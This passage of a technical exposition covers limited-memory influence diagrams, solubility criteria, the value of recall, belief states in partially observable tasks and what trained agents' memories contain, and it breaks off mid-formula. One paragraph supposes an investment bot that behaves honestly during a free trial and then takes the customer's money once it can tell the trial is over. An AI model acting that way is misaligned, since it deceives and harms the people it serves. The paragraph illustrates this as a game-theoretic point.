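Analysts traditionally assumed *no-forgetting*, which means that at each decision the agent remembers everything it knew and did at earlier decisions. A limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID, drops this assumption. The agent remembers an earlier observation or action only if the graph has an arrow from it to the current decision.

Nilsson and Lauritzen illustrate this with a breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it. The pig may catch a disease that lowers its price. Each month a vet gives it an imperfect test, and the breeder must decide whether to pay for treatment. If he keeps no records of individual pigs, he knows only the current test result, not the earlier results and treatments.

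Without records, the best response to a positive test in the second month depends on the breeder's rule for the first. If he treated every pig that tested positive, fewer pigs are now ill, so a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm than if he had treated none. With records, he knows what happened to this particular pig, so knowing his first-month rule adds no information.

A graph is *soluble* if the agent can always choose its rules one at a time, without this difficulty. To test for solubility, add a new parent Πⱼ to each decision Dⱼ, representing the rule the agent follows there. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i,

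{Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁} ⊥ U_{Dᵢ} | {Dᵢ} ∪ (all observations of Dᵢ),

where U_{Dᵢ} is the set of utilities that Dᵢ can affect. The agent can then find an optimal policy by working backwards. It picks the best rule for the last decision, treats that decision as a chance node that follows the rule, and moves to the one before. Because the earlier rules make no difference to the choice, the calculation can simply assume that the earlier decisions are random.

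No-forgetting guarantees solubility, but a graph with some forgetting can also be soluble. If the grade predictor no longer observes the flag, it forgets an earlier decision, but the graph remains soluble because the predictor still observes the high school.

### The criterion for soluble graphs

Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that if the minimal reduction lacks the link from an observation to a decision, the observation has no value for that decision in any problem with the same graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for chance nodes in soluble graphs: if the minimal reduction keeps the link from a chance node X to a decision D, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes X material for D (Theorem 7). As with a single decision, one can test an unobserved variable by first adding a link from it to the decision, provided the new graph is still soluble.

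They apply it to a model in which, at each step, a person suggests an action and an AI system sees the suggestion and decides what to do. The minimal reduction keeps all the links from the suggestions to the system's actions, so the suggestions can be material. This supports an earlier claim by Milli and colleagues that such a system can learn about its reward from a person's orders.

The proof is harder than for a single decision because the effect of one decision may have to pass through another. Suppose D₁ observes a fair bit X and sends a message V to D₂, which observes both V and X. The obvious reward, 1 if D₂'s action matches X, does not make X valuable to D₁. D₁ could copy X into the message and D₂ could repeat it, but D₂ can do just as well by ignoring the message and reading X directly.

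The remedy is to give D₂ a reason to use the message. Let Q be a hidden string of two fair bits, at positions 0 and 1. The message V selects a position, and D₂ gets to see the bit of Q at that position. D₂ must then name a position i and a bit b, and the utility is

U = [Q at position i equals b] + [i = X],

where each bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If D₁ sees X, it can select position X. D₂ then names that position and the bit it has seen there, and earns 2.

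If D₁ does not see X, it selects the right position only half the time. When it selects the wrong one, D₂ can name the bit it has seen for a utility of 1, or name position X and guess the bit there for an expected utility of 1.5. The best attainable expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so X is worth 0.25 to D₁. D₂ can still read X itself, but it now also needs one bit of Q, and it depends on D₁ to reveal the right one.

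In a longer chain, each later decision needs a task like this, and a task may introduce further information links that need their own tasks. Van Merwijk and colleagues arrange the tasks in a tree and copy any node that several tasks share, so that the tasks do not interfere. They prove that merging the copies again preserves a positive value of information. They can then solve the tasks from the last decision to the first. This requires solubility, which ensures that the best rule for a later decision does not depend on the rules before it.

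Theorem 7 does not cover an agent that observes its own past decision. In the graph with arrows D₁ → D₂, D₂ → U and D₁ → U, the agent might earn 1 for choosing the same action twice. The path D₁ → U is open, so D₁ is requisite for D₂. Yet the agent doesn't need to observe its first action, because it can plan to choose 0 both times. The same is true for any other payoffs on this graph, because the agent can work out the best pair of actions in advance. Nilsson and Lauritzen's criterion is therefore incomplete for links from past decisions.

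### An action that carries a forgotten observation

Planning ahead works in that example because the first decision depends on nothing uncertain. Carey and colleagues give an example in which the first decision, D₁, depends on a fair bit Z, which the agent then forgets. When making the second decision, D₂, the agent observes D₁ but not Z. It earns 1 if D₂ matches Z and 0 otherwise, so D₁ affects the utility only through D₂.

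| Rule for D₁ | Best rule for D₂ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Z | Copy D₁ | 1 |
| Reverse Z | Reverse D₁ | 1 |
| Always 0, or always 1 | Any | 0.5 |

The agent can use its first action to record information for its second decision. If D₂ cannot see D₁, no policy does better than 0.5, so observing D₁ is worth 0.5. Observing Z would be worth the same if D₂ could otherwise see neither D₁ nor Z.

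The graph is insoluble because the best rule for D₂ depends on the rule for D₁. An agent that copies Z at the first decision and reverses D₁ at the second earns 0, although each rule is part of an optimal policy.

An agent might even give up some utility to leave such a note. If choosing 1 at the first decision reduces utility by 0.2, the policy that copies both times still has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.5 without the link from D₁ to D₂. An observer who looked only at the immediate effects of the first action would see a loss with no benefit. Similarly, a pig breeder who has lost last month's test result but remembers treating the pig can infer that the test was probably positive.

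If the agent could observe Z directly at D₂, D₁ would be a nonrequisite observation there. So the value of observing a past action depends on what else the agent remembers. An agent that keeps an adequate summary of its history, such as the belief states in the next section, has less need to infer the past from its own actions.

### Implied variables and insoluble graphs

These problems always have a deterministic optimal policy, which helps identify when a past action is redundant. A randomised policy's expected utility is an average over deterministic policies, so at least one of them does at least as well. Under a deterministic policy, what the agent observed at a decision determines what it did there.

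This leads to the idea of *implied variables*, which are found by starting with a set of known variables, adding every decision whose observations are all in the set, and repeating until nothing changes. In the example where the agent earns 1 for choosing the same action twice, D₁ has no observations, so it is implied even when nothing is known. Treating D₁ as known blocks the path D₁ → U, which correctly shows that the agent does not need to observe D₁ when choosing D₂. In the forgotten-bit example, D₁ is not implied when Z is unknown, so the path D₁ ← Z → U stays open.

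Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion for insoluble graphs, which Carey and colleagues restate, uses implied variables and can rule out observations that pass the link-by-link test. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 in the morning and again in the evening, and its utility depends only on the two choices. By evening it has forgotten the morning's choice. A coin on the table shows the same side both times. The coin is requisite for each choice because it is connected to the utility through the other choice. But the agent can plan the best pair of choices in advance, so the coin is worthless.

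The criterion considers several decisions together and asks whether the agent could do without certain observations at all of them. It requires an ordering of these decisions, the observations to be withheld and the observations that remain, such that three conditions hold:

- **Condition I.** Given the decisions, the remaining observations and whatever these imply, the utility is independent of the rules the agent follows at those decisions.
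- **Condition II.** Each remaining observation is independent of the earlier rules, the earlier withheld observations and a chosen set of background variables, given the earlier decisions and remaining observations and whatever these imply.
- **Condition III.** Everything a decision observes comes before it in the ordering, and everything it affects comes after it.

The final step is to check whether each decision can compute a substitute for the withheld observations from the information it still has. For the coin, the substitute can be an imaginary coin that always lands heads. Both decisions use the same one, so they remain coordinated. This extends the single-decision proof, which also uses substitute values, to decisions that must share the same substitute.

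In the coin example, condition I holds because once we know both choices, we can learn only about the coin from the rules behind them, and the coin has no other connection to the utility. Condition I fails in the forgotten-bit example. If D₂ chose 1 and we learn that its rule was to copy D₁, we know that D₁ was also 1, which can tell us about Z and therefore about the utility.

As with the two displays, some optimal policies still use the worthless coin. If the agent earns 1 for matching choices, it can follow the coin both times. Hiding the coin from that policy in the evening could then lower its return.

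Carey and colleagues proved that condition I is necessary in the following sense. If every decision in a graph can affect the utility, every observation is requisite by the single-decision test, and a version of condition I that covers all the decisions fails for every observation, then for each information link, including links from past decisions, there is a problem in which the observation is material. The result does not require solubility.

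The proof has to ensure that other decisions cannot pass on the information that a missing observation would have provided. For example, suppose a final decision D sees a bit Z and a helper's action. The helper sees Z and W, the XOR of Z and a hidden bit Q. If D earns 1 for matching Q, the helper can decode Q and pass it on, so D does not need Z.

To prevent this, Carey and colleagues let Q have two bits, let W be the bit at position Z, and limit the helper's action to one bit. D now earns 1 for naming a position and the correct bit there. If D sees Z, the helper passes on W and D is always right. If D does not see Z, the helper can't communicate both the position and the bit, so D's best expected utility is 0.75. For example, D can achieve this by always naming position 0 and relying on the helper for the bit whenever the helper has seen it.

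It remains open whether conditions II and III and the final step are also necessary. In one graph, Carey and colleagues make an observation valuable by adding noise to another route by which the agent could learn it. Removing the observation then lowers the best expected utility from 10.99 to 10.95. But if two more decisions relay the noisy signal, the agent can combine their actions by XOR to recover the missing bit and reach the maximum of 11 without the observation. This way of making the observation valuable therefore fails, though the observation may still be valuable in other problems with that graph.

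*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the result as one step closer to a complete criterion. The thesis is theoretical and has no experiments with AI systems. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also covers the problem of choosing what an agent should observe, as part of a wider task in which the agent chooses where to intervene as well.

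### The value of recall

The graphical criteria show whether memory could help, but not by how much. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the benefit as the utility a player gets with perfect recall divided by the utility it gets without it. They represent a problem as a tree of chance events and actions, and group the points a player cannot tell apart into *information sets*. To give the player perfect recall, they split these sets just enough for it to remember everything it once knew.

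In one of their examples, the best expected utility is 2/3 without recall and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall is 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 9/4. The player can get 2 if it also learns the outcome of a chance event that it never observed, but this further gain comes from new information rather than recall. In the forgotten-bit problem, if D₂ observes neither Z nor D₁, the value of recall is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

For a single player that plays optimally, Berker and colleagues trace all losses from forgetting to chance, as in the forgotten-bit problem, and to *absentmindedness*, which means that the player can reach the same information set more than once in a single run. For example, a driver must go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but cannot tell them apart or remember passing the first. Going straight at both fails, and so does turning at the first. The driver does best by going straight with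 probability 1/2 at each junction, which succeeds with probability 1/4, whereas a driver with recall would always succeed.

An influence diagram gives each decision its own node and its own rule. This prevents absentmindedness, so deterministic policies are enough. A trained policy often applies the same rule at every step. If it has no memory and two steps look identical, it cannot tell them apart, like the absentminded driver. A diagram with separate rules for the two steps would overstate what such a policy can achieve.

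Recall, like other information, can do harm when there is more than one player. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that a customer can first use in a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it has reason to behave honestly throughout, since cheating during the trial would end the relationship. If it can tell, it will behave well during the trial and then take the money. The customer foresees this and declines to use the bot, which leaves both worse off.

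### The difficulty of exact answers

Berker and colleagues also show that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute or approximate, even for one player, so no known algorithm is fast on all large problems. Choosing which memories to restore under a fixed budget is also NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the optimal strategy for any given set of memories.

In *What You Earn from What You Learn* (October 2026), Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues study a question that lies between the graphical test and the value of information in a particular problem. They fix the tree and what the agent knows at each point, then ask for the largest factor by which extra information could raise the best expected utility, over all nonnegative payoffs. Their results assume no absentmindedness.

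This ratio comes from a graph whose points are the outcomes that a chosen plan of the better-informed agent can reach. A line joins two points if no single plan of the less-informed agent could reach both outcomes, because they require different actions in situations that this agent cannot tell apart. For example, a buyer who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones cannot plan to buy the good ones and decline the bad ones. An inspection makes this possible and can at most double the buyer's expected utility.

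The ratio for a given plan comes from colouring this graph. In an ordinary colouring, joined points must have different colours, so a single plan of the less-informed agent can reach all the outcomes that share a colour. A fractional colouring lets each point divide its colour among several such groups, much as an agent could randomise among its plans. The ratio is the smallest total amount of colour needed, called the *fractional chromatic number*. Berker and colleagues prove that the value of the information is the largest such number across all the better-informed agent's plans. The exact chance probabilities do not affect this value, because suitable payoffs can compensate for them.

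One of their examples uses five outcomes arranged in a ring. The agent sees which outcome is drawn at random, then forgets it. On the way to the outcome, the agent passes two junctions, each shared with the route to a neighbouring outcome, and the two routes that share a junction require opposite turns there. An agent that remembers the outcome can always take the correct turns, but one that has forgotten it must use a fixed set of turns, which works for at most two of the five outcomes because neighbours conflict. If the outcomes are equally likely and reaching the drawn one gives a reward of 1, the best expected reward is 1 with recall and 2/5 without it. The ratio is 5/2, which is also the fractional chromatic number of the ring.

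How hard the ratio is to compute depends on what kind of information the agent gains. If the agent already has perfect recall and gains perfect information, deciding whether the ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Such a problem may be hard to solve, but a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Here the proof is a plan for the informed agent. The conflict graphs have a special structure, so the fractional chromatic number equals the size of the largest group of outcomes that all conflict with one another. This size is easy to find for any one plan, and it is always a whole number, so the ratio is too.

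For recall, the conflict graph can take any form, and even checking a proposed plan is hard. The problem is to decide whether there is a plan for the remembering agent such that every fractional colouring of its conflict graph uses at least the threshold amount of colour. This problem is complete for the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP to questions with alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". Computer scientists widely believe such problems are harder than those in NP. Programs called SAT solvers often handle large NP problems in practice, but Berker and colleagues point out that this approach does not carry over to the value of recall.

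These are worst-case results for trees written out in full. Small problems remain manageable because a computer can list all the policies. Berker and colleagues also give an algorithm for perfect information that runs in polynomial time if each information set contains only a few points. But an influence diagram can be exponentially smaller than the corresponding tree, so a simple-looking diagram may represent a very large calculation.

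The graphical test avoids this calculation because it does not compute a value. In a soluble problem, a designer can find the minimal reduction quickly and then, if the probabilities and payoffs are known, work backwards to calculate what each remaining observation is worth. This can still take a lot of computation when many variables interact. In an insoluble problem, no criterion is known to be complete, and the designer has no general way to optimise one decision at a time. The designer of a large system with limited memory may therefore be able to show that an observation could matter but be unable to calculate whether it does.

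## Hidden states and what must be remembered

An agent with a long memory has many observations at every decision, most of them from the past. Whether the graphical test can rule out the past ones depends mainly on whether the agent sees the *state*, the variables that, together with the action, determine the probabilities of the next reward and the next state.

### Three steps with and without the state

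Two graphs each have three time steps. In both, the state moves from S₁ to S₂ to S₃, the agent takes an action Aₜ at each step, and the reward Rₜ depends on the current state and action. The agent remembers everything it has observed and done. In one graph it observes the state directly, and in the other it observes only a reading Oₜ that depends on the state.

| Node | Arrows into it if the agent sees the state | Arrows into it if the state is hidden |
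|---|---|---|
| S₂ | S₁, A₁ | S₁, A₁ |
| S₃ | S₂, A₂ | S₂, A₂ |
| Rₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ |
| Oₜ | not in the graph | Sₜ |
| A₁ | S₁ | O₁ |
| A₂ | S₁, A₁, S₂ | O₁, A₁, O₂ |
| A₃ | S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂, S₃ | O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, O₃ |

The test starts at the last decision, A₃, which can affect only R₃. If the agent sees the state, S₃ and A₃ are known, and they are the only nodes with arrows into R₃. Every path from the past to R₃ goes through one of them, so all four links from the past into A₃ are nonrequisite. Once those links are removed, S₂ and A₂ block every path from S₁ and A₁ to the later rewards, so the links from S₁ and A₁ into A₂ are nonrequisite too. The order matters because in the original graph the path S₁ → A₃ → R₃ is open when testing S₁ for A₂. The minimal reduction keeps three of the nine information links, one from each state to the action at the same step.

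If the state is hidden, the path O₁ ← S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ passes only through unknown nodes. It stays open even though the agent also knows O₂ and O₃, so O₁ is requisite for A₃. All the other information links are kept because of similar paths. Over T steps there are T² such links, and the test keeps T of them if the agent sees the state and all of them if it doesn't.

Some of the links that the test keeps are still worthless. With full memory, the past actions are implied variables, so the agent doesn't need to remember them separately. The earlier readings are also worthless if the readings happen to reveal the state exactly, because the latest one is then enough. The test keeps them anyway, just as it keeps both displays of the same coin.

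### Replacing the history with a belief

The graph with hidden states is a small *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. To specify one fully, a designer gives the probability of each possible first state, of each next state given the current state and action, and of each observation given the state. The designer also sets the rewards and usually a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

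With two possible actions and two possible readings, an agent can face 32 histories at the third step and more than 500,000 at the tenth. A policy with a separate rule for each history is therefore practical only for short tasks, as *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) notes in a discussion of robot memory. A common alternative is to summarise the history as a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done.

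Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, a the action and o′ the new observation, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o′ | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the final term makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take the pig breeder from the previous section, now with good records. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a pig is ill, and he doesn't treat it. Over a month, an untreated ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9 and an untreated healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.1. Before the next test, the probability of illness is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. If it comes back positive, the new probability is

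(0.26 × 0.8) ÷ (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.1) = 0.208 ÷ 0.282 ≈ 0.74.

If it comes back negative, the probability falls to about 0.07.

This calculation used the earlier figure of 0.2, the decision not to treat and the new test result, but not the older tests and treatments that led to the 0.2. If we hold the same belief about two pigs with different records, they therefore need the same treatment now, and our beliefs about them will still match next month if they get the same treatment and test result. For example, two positive results and one negative from tests on the same day lead to the same belief in any order, as long as the tests' errors are independent given the pig's health.

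*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) states the general result that the best return an agent can attain after any history depends on that history only through the belief. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*.

The graphical test cannot find this result in the original graph. Adding a belief node that the agent observes leaves the path from O₁ through the hidden states to R₃ open, because the independence comes from Bayes' rule, which the arrows don't show. But a designer can draw a new graph with beliefs in place of states, B₁ → B₂ → B₃. The agent observes each belief, so the test removes every link from the past, as it does when the agent sees the state.

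The belief for one pig is a single number, but in general a belief's size grows with the number of states. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that computing a belief requires a model of the task and is usually intractable when the state space is large or continuous. A trained policy has to learn a summary that takes less computation.

### The part of the belief that matters

A smaller summary can leave out anything with no bearing on reward. Suppose the vet also tests a neighbour's pig, which lives apart from the breeder's pig and doesn't affect the breeder's income. The full state now has two independent factors, the health of each pig. Suppose the probability of illness is 0.74 for the breeder's pig and 0.40 for the neighbour's, and the neighbour's pig then tests negative.

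| Breeder's pig | Neighbour's pig | Belief before the neighbour's test | Belief after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ill | Healthy | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Healthy | Ill | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 0.16 | 0.23 |

All four probabilities change, but the first two rows still add up to 0.74. The expected income from treating or not treating the breeder's pig depends only on that total, so the breeder can forget about the neighbour's pig. The graphical test gives the same result, because the neighbour's results have no path to the breeder's income except through the breeder's own decisions, and the backward sweep removes those links.

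This works only if the observations separate the two factors. Suppose the breeder's pig has a 0.26 probability of illness before the test, and the vet reports only the total number of positive results, which is one. If the neighbour's pig is certainly healthy, the breeder's pig is ill with probability 0.59. If the neighbour's pig is certainly ill, the probability is only 0.13, because the neighbour's pig probably caused the positive result. The total is a collider, so a factor that never affects reward can still help the breeder interpret what he observes.

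Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, take the idea further for continuous control tasks such as walking robots. They argue that memory needs to hold only what the optimal action depends on, which is the gradient of the value function. This gradient measures how much a slight change in each state variable would change the best attainable result. A variable that never affects the result has a gradient of zero, so memory doesn't need to hold information about it.

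What an agent needs to remember also changes during a task. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates the smallest memory that lets a policy reproduce an expert's behaviour. In one task, a robot grasps an object and then places it, and at each step it chooses between two options based on something it saw earlier. Until the grasp, it needs 2 bits to remember which of the four combinations applies. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after the placement none. A policy can also drop information before using it if a later observation will restore it in time.

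### Short windows and small memories

Many policies receive only a fixed window of recent observations. *Chronos* (2026) explains that, for robots that learn from demonstrations, this is adequate only if the window is a sufficient statistic for the expert's decision. Otherwise, two histories that require different actions can end in the same window.

Whether a short window is enough depends on the task. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) classifies ten simple games by how far back the reward depends on the history. In a version of Breakout where the ball disappears, a fixed number of recent frames is enough. In MineSweeper, the player may need information from any point in the game, so no fixed window is enough for games of every length.

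A policy may instead use a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it at each step using the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this update has the same form as the belief update. Unlike an exact belief, the list may lose information that the agent will need.

Forgetting an observation changes which other observations are useful. Imagine a T-shaped maze with a sign at the entrance that shows which way to turn at the far end to find treasure. Someone has copied the sign's direction onto an arrow at the junction, with a 90% chance of copying it correctly. The arrow depends on the treasure's location only through the sign. An agent that remembers the sign therefore doesn't need the arrow, which is nonrequisite because the sign blocks its only path to the reward in the causal graph. If the agent has forgotten the sign,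 that path is open, and the arrow raises its chance of finding the treasure from 0.5 to 0.9.

The agent could also use an earlier action to record what the sign showed, as in the forgotten-bit problem. For example, it could walk along the left or right wall depending on the sign.

The test therefore gives the wrong answer if the graph includes memory that the policy doesn't have. A designer who assumes full memory would dismiss the painted arrow, although a policy with a short window may depend on it completely. With a window, the designer knows which observations are available to the policy. A recurrent network could remember the sign for the whole corridor, but whether it does depends on training.

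### What trained memories contain

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether training produces something like a belief. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the *Q-function*, which gives the best attainable return for each action after a given history. During training, they estimated the *mutual information* between each network's memory and the correct belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

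One of the tasks was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 steps long, where the first observation shows which way to turn. The maze has 102 non-terminal states, so a perfect belief contains about 6.67 bits. The mutual information rose as the networks learned, and the best policies reached about 6.5 bits. No network below 5 bits attained the maximum return. Across all networks, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82. In four other tasks, including a longer maze and a walk over a mountain with only a noisy altitude reading, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

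These figures can mislead because most of the information in this maze is about position. The 51 positions account for 5.67 bits and the direction of the turn for only 1. A memory that recorded position perfectly but not the sign would therefore score 5.67 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time. An agent that can see when it has reached the junction needs to remember only the sign. Tracking position still helps the network because it is trained to predict discounted reward, which depends on how far away the treasure is. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary than the optimal policy does. An observation can therefore help predict the return even if it isn't needed to choose the action.

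They also added one or more irrelevant variables, which drifted at random, gave noisy readings and never affected the reward. During training, the network's memory came to contain more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. This supports the prediction from the graph, but the irrelevant information did not disappear. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still contained more information about them than about the relevant state, partly because there was much more to know about them.

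Training doesn't always produce the summary recommended in theory. Leeftink and colleagues trained recurrent policies to stabilise a system for which they could compute the optimal value gradients. When they trained with reward alone, most of the policies' memories contained no more information about those gradients than a linear readout could extract from the state. When training also rewarded the memory for matching an estimate of the gradient, nearly all of them contained more. The memories trained on reward alone could still have supported good actions by holding useful information in some other form.

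**Blind navigation.** In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that had to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received the goal, its own position and the direction it was facing, but had no camera or collision sensor. The hidden part of the state was therefore the layout of the house. The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered.

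Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of the past the agents used by rebuilding their memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. Agents trained from the start with a window of 256 steps also did worse than agents with unlimited memory. This second comparison matters because the first test could exaggerate the effect, since its agents had never learned to work with a shortened memory.

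A linear classifier could predict from the agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent had just hit something, although the agent had to infer this from how far it moved. Another network reconstructed the floor plan from the memory. Overlap with the real plan was measured as the area that both plans mark as free, divided by the area that either does. It averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the network used the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path.

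Wijmans and colleagues also gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which then had to travel between the same two points. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% on a measure of success and path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored about 13 points lower than those with a trained agent's memory, so the memory's contents account for roughly 13 points of the 22-point difference. This experiment changes the memory and measures the effect on behaviour, which makes it stronger evidence of use than showing that a classifier can extract information from the memory.

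The agents' memories were also selective. A decoder had more trouble recovering an agent's positions during a detour that looped back on itself than its positions on the rest of the path. This fits the idea that an agent needs to remember only what helps it reach the goal.

Two further results show how much this depends on the task. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned the shortest routes and succeeded every time there, but never in a new house. The layout was effectively constant during training, so the agent didn't need to work it out from experience. Wijmans and colleagues also gave agents a depth camera and found no convincing evidence of a map in the agents' memory. They suggest that training finds simpler solutions when these are available. Seeing the walls may also replace some of what a blind agent has to remember.

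**Memory in fully observed tasks.** If the agent sees the state, the graph predicts that an optimal policy can ignore the past. *μVLA* (2026) compares robot policies with and without recurrent memory on tasks where the current observation is enough. The policy with memory succeeded 96.2% of the time, at least as often as the one without, but the success rate doesn't show whether the policy ignored its memory.

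Wang and colleagues looked at this more directly, using pairs of games that differ only in whether part of the state is hidden. They trained policies with seven types of memory and calculated how sensitive the final value estimates were to each earlier observation. In the fully observed games, the sensitivity was spread across the whole run for every type of memory and every game, although they had expected all of it to fall in the last third.

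The prediction clearly fails here for value estimates, but the irrelevant past doesn't necessarily affect actions. A past observation could raise the estimated value of every action by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged. But Wang and colleagues also found that unusual events could disrupt a policy's memory and alter its behaviour long afterwards. An irrelevant memory that has no effect in familiar situations may therefore affect actions in new ones.

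Training can also lead a policy to rely too little on its memory. According to *SmoLSTM* (2026), robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations learn to respond only to the current camera images, because this is the fastest way to reduce the training error. The method therefore hides the entire observation at 15% of training steps, so that the policy has to use its memory at those steps.

### Choosing where to look

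Some agents also decide what to observe. In an influence diagram, where to look is a decision that affects reward through an observation and a later action. The observation is valuable only as far as it improves that action, so one might expect an agent trained on reward to look at whatever is most useful.

Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, tested this in a game where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. The agent could see only 6.25% of the screen at a time, through a square window that it could move anywhere. A separate part of the system stored the glimpses and used them to estimate the full screen. They trained one policy to move the window using the game's reward and another using surprise, meaning the error in the estimated screen where the window was placed.

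The policy trained on the game's reward spread its glimpses over much of the screen, while the policy trained on surprise learned to follow moving objects. The surprise-trained policy's average reconstruction error was 0.052, compared with 0.083 for the policy trained on reward and 0.061 for random glimpses. It also led to higher game scores, though not as high as those of an agent that saw the whole screen.

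Sahni and Isbell suggest that the game's reward did not signal clearly enough where to look. One likely difficulty is that a good glimpse brings no reward until the agent has learned to act on it, which it can't do without good glimpses. This makes looking and acting complements, like the two bits in the XOR problem.

A viewing policy trained on surprise has a different drawback. It looks at whatever is hard to predict, even when that doesn't affect the reward. Sahni and Isbell mention the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching random events. In a simpler grid game, their surprise-trained policy again produced the best reconstructions, but all the viewing policies earned similar rewards, so the extra information had little or no value to the agent.

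Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, found a similar weakness in training on reward alone. On 26 Atari games, they trained one policy to play and another to move the visible window. In addition to using the game's reward, they penalised views from which a separate network could not infer the agent's last action. With a window of 50 by 50 pixels on an 84-by-84 screen, the full method scored 0.805, where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees the whole screen. Without the penalty it scored 0.421, only slightly better than the 0.367 for random views.

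The trained viewing policies chose sensible views in several games. In *Battlezone*, the window stayed near the gun sight and the area where enemies appear, and in *Boxing* it followed the fighters. But the penalty favours views that show the effects of the agent's own actions, so these patterns don't reflect only what is valuable for the game.

When Shang and Ryoo added a blurred view of the rest of the screen, their agent scored higher overall than an agent that saw the whole screen sharply. Extra detail cannot lower the score of an optimal policy, so the advantage must come from how the agents learned during the one million training steps each received.

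## What the test does and does not imply about a trained policy

The graphical test describes optimal policies, but a designer usually wants to know about a trained one. To predict that a trained grade predictor will ignore gender because gender is nonrequisite, the designer must assume that:

- the graph is right for the data or environment that the system trains on;
- the utility node is the objective that training optimises;
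- training reaches a policy that is close to optimal;
- among policies that perform about equally well, training picks one that ignores whatever it can.

The opposite prediction, that a policy will use a valuable observation, doesn't need the last assumption, which makes it much safer.

### The graph, the objective and the optimum

A graph that is right for a population can be wrong for the training data. Suppose the university trains its model only on students who answered a survey, and that women and students with good grades were both more likely to answer. Answering is then a collider (gender → answered ← grade), and selecting on it opens the path between gender and grades. Gender therefore gives information about grades in the training data, although it gives none in the full cohort, and the predictor may improve its training score by using it.

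The graph can also overstate what a policy needs. A graph that represents the layout as uncertain would do this for the blind navigation agent that trained in a single house.

The training objective often includes more than the reward. If developers also train a network to predict its next observation, the graph needs another utility node for that term, which can make an otherwise nonrequisite observation requisite. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning often does not pursue the same reward after training, especially in an environment that differs from the training one. In that case, a graph of the training task is little help in predicting which inputs affect the system's behaviour in the new environment.

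Training can also stop well short of the optimum. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is told whether to reach the upper or the lower end, but the "up" and "down" actions are swapped in one of the world's two versions. Most of the agents had no input that showed which version they were in. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by committing to one arm, but the trained agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time because they often remained at the fork until time ran out. Even an agent with a recurrent memory and a direct input for the version succeeded only 78% of the time, while a simpler network with that input always succeeded. The success rates for trained agents are averages over eight training runs.

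### What a high score proves

Value of information guarantees that a trained policy uses an observation X in one case, when the policy's expected utility falls short of the optimum by less than X's value of information. Let V be the best attainable expected utility with X and V₀ the best without it, so that X's value of information is V − V₀. A policy that ignores X doesn't need to observe it, so its expected utility cannot exceed V₀. Any policy with expected utility above V₀ must therefore use X.

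An agent whose only input is the sensor with accuracy 0.8 can score 0.8 with the sensor and 0.5 without it, so the sensor is worth 0.3. A trained policy with an expected score of 0.7 is only 0.1 below the best possible score. That shortfall is less than 0.3, so the policy must use the sensor. This proof requires no access to the network and no assumptions about training. It does require a reliable estimate of the expected score, but that is easy to get here, because a policy that ignored the sensor would make 70 or more correct calls in only about one of every 25,000 runs of 100 calls.

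In this problem the score even shows how much the policy uses the sensor. Let r be the probability that the policy calls 1 when the sensor reads 1, minus the probability that it calls 1 when the sensor reads 0. The expected score is

0.5 + 0.3r,

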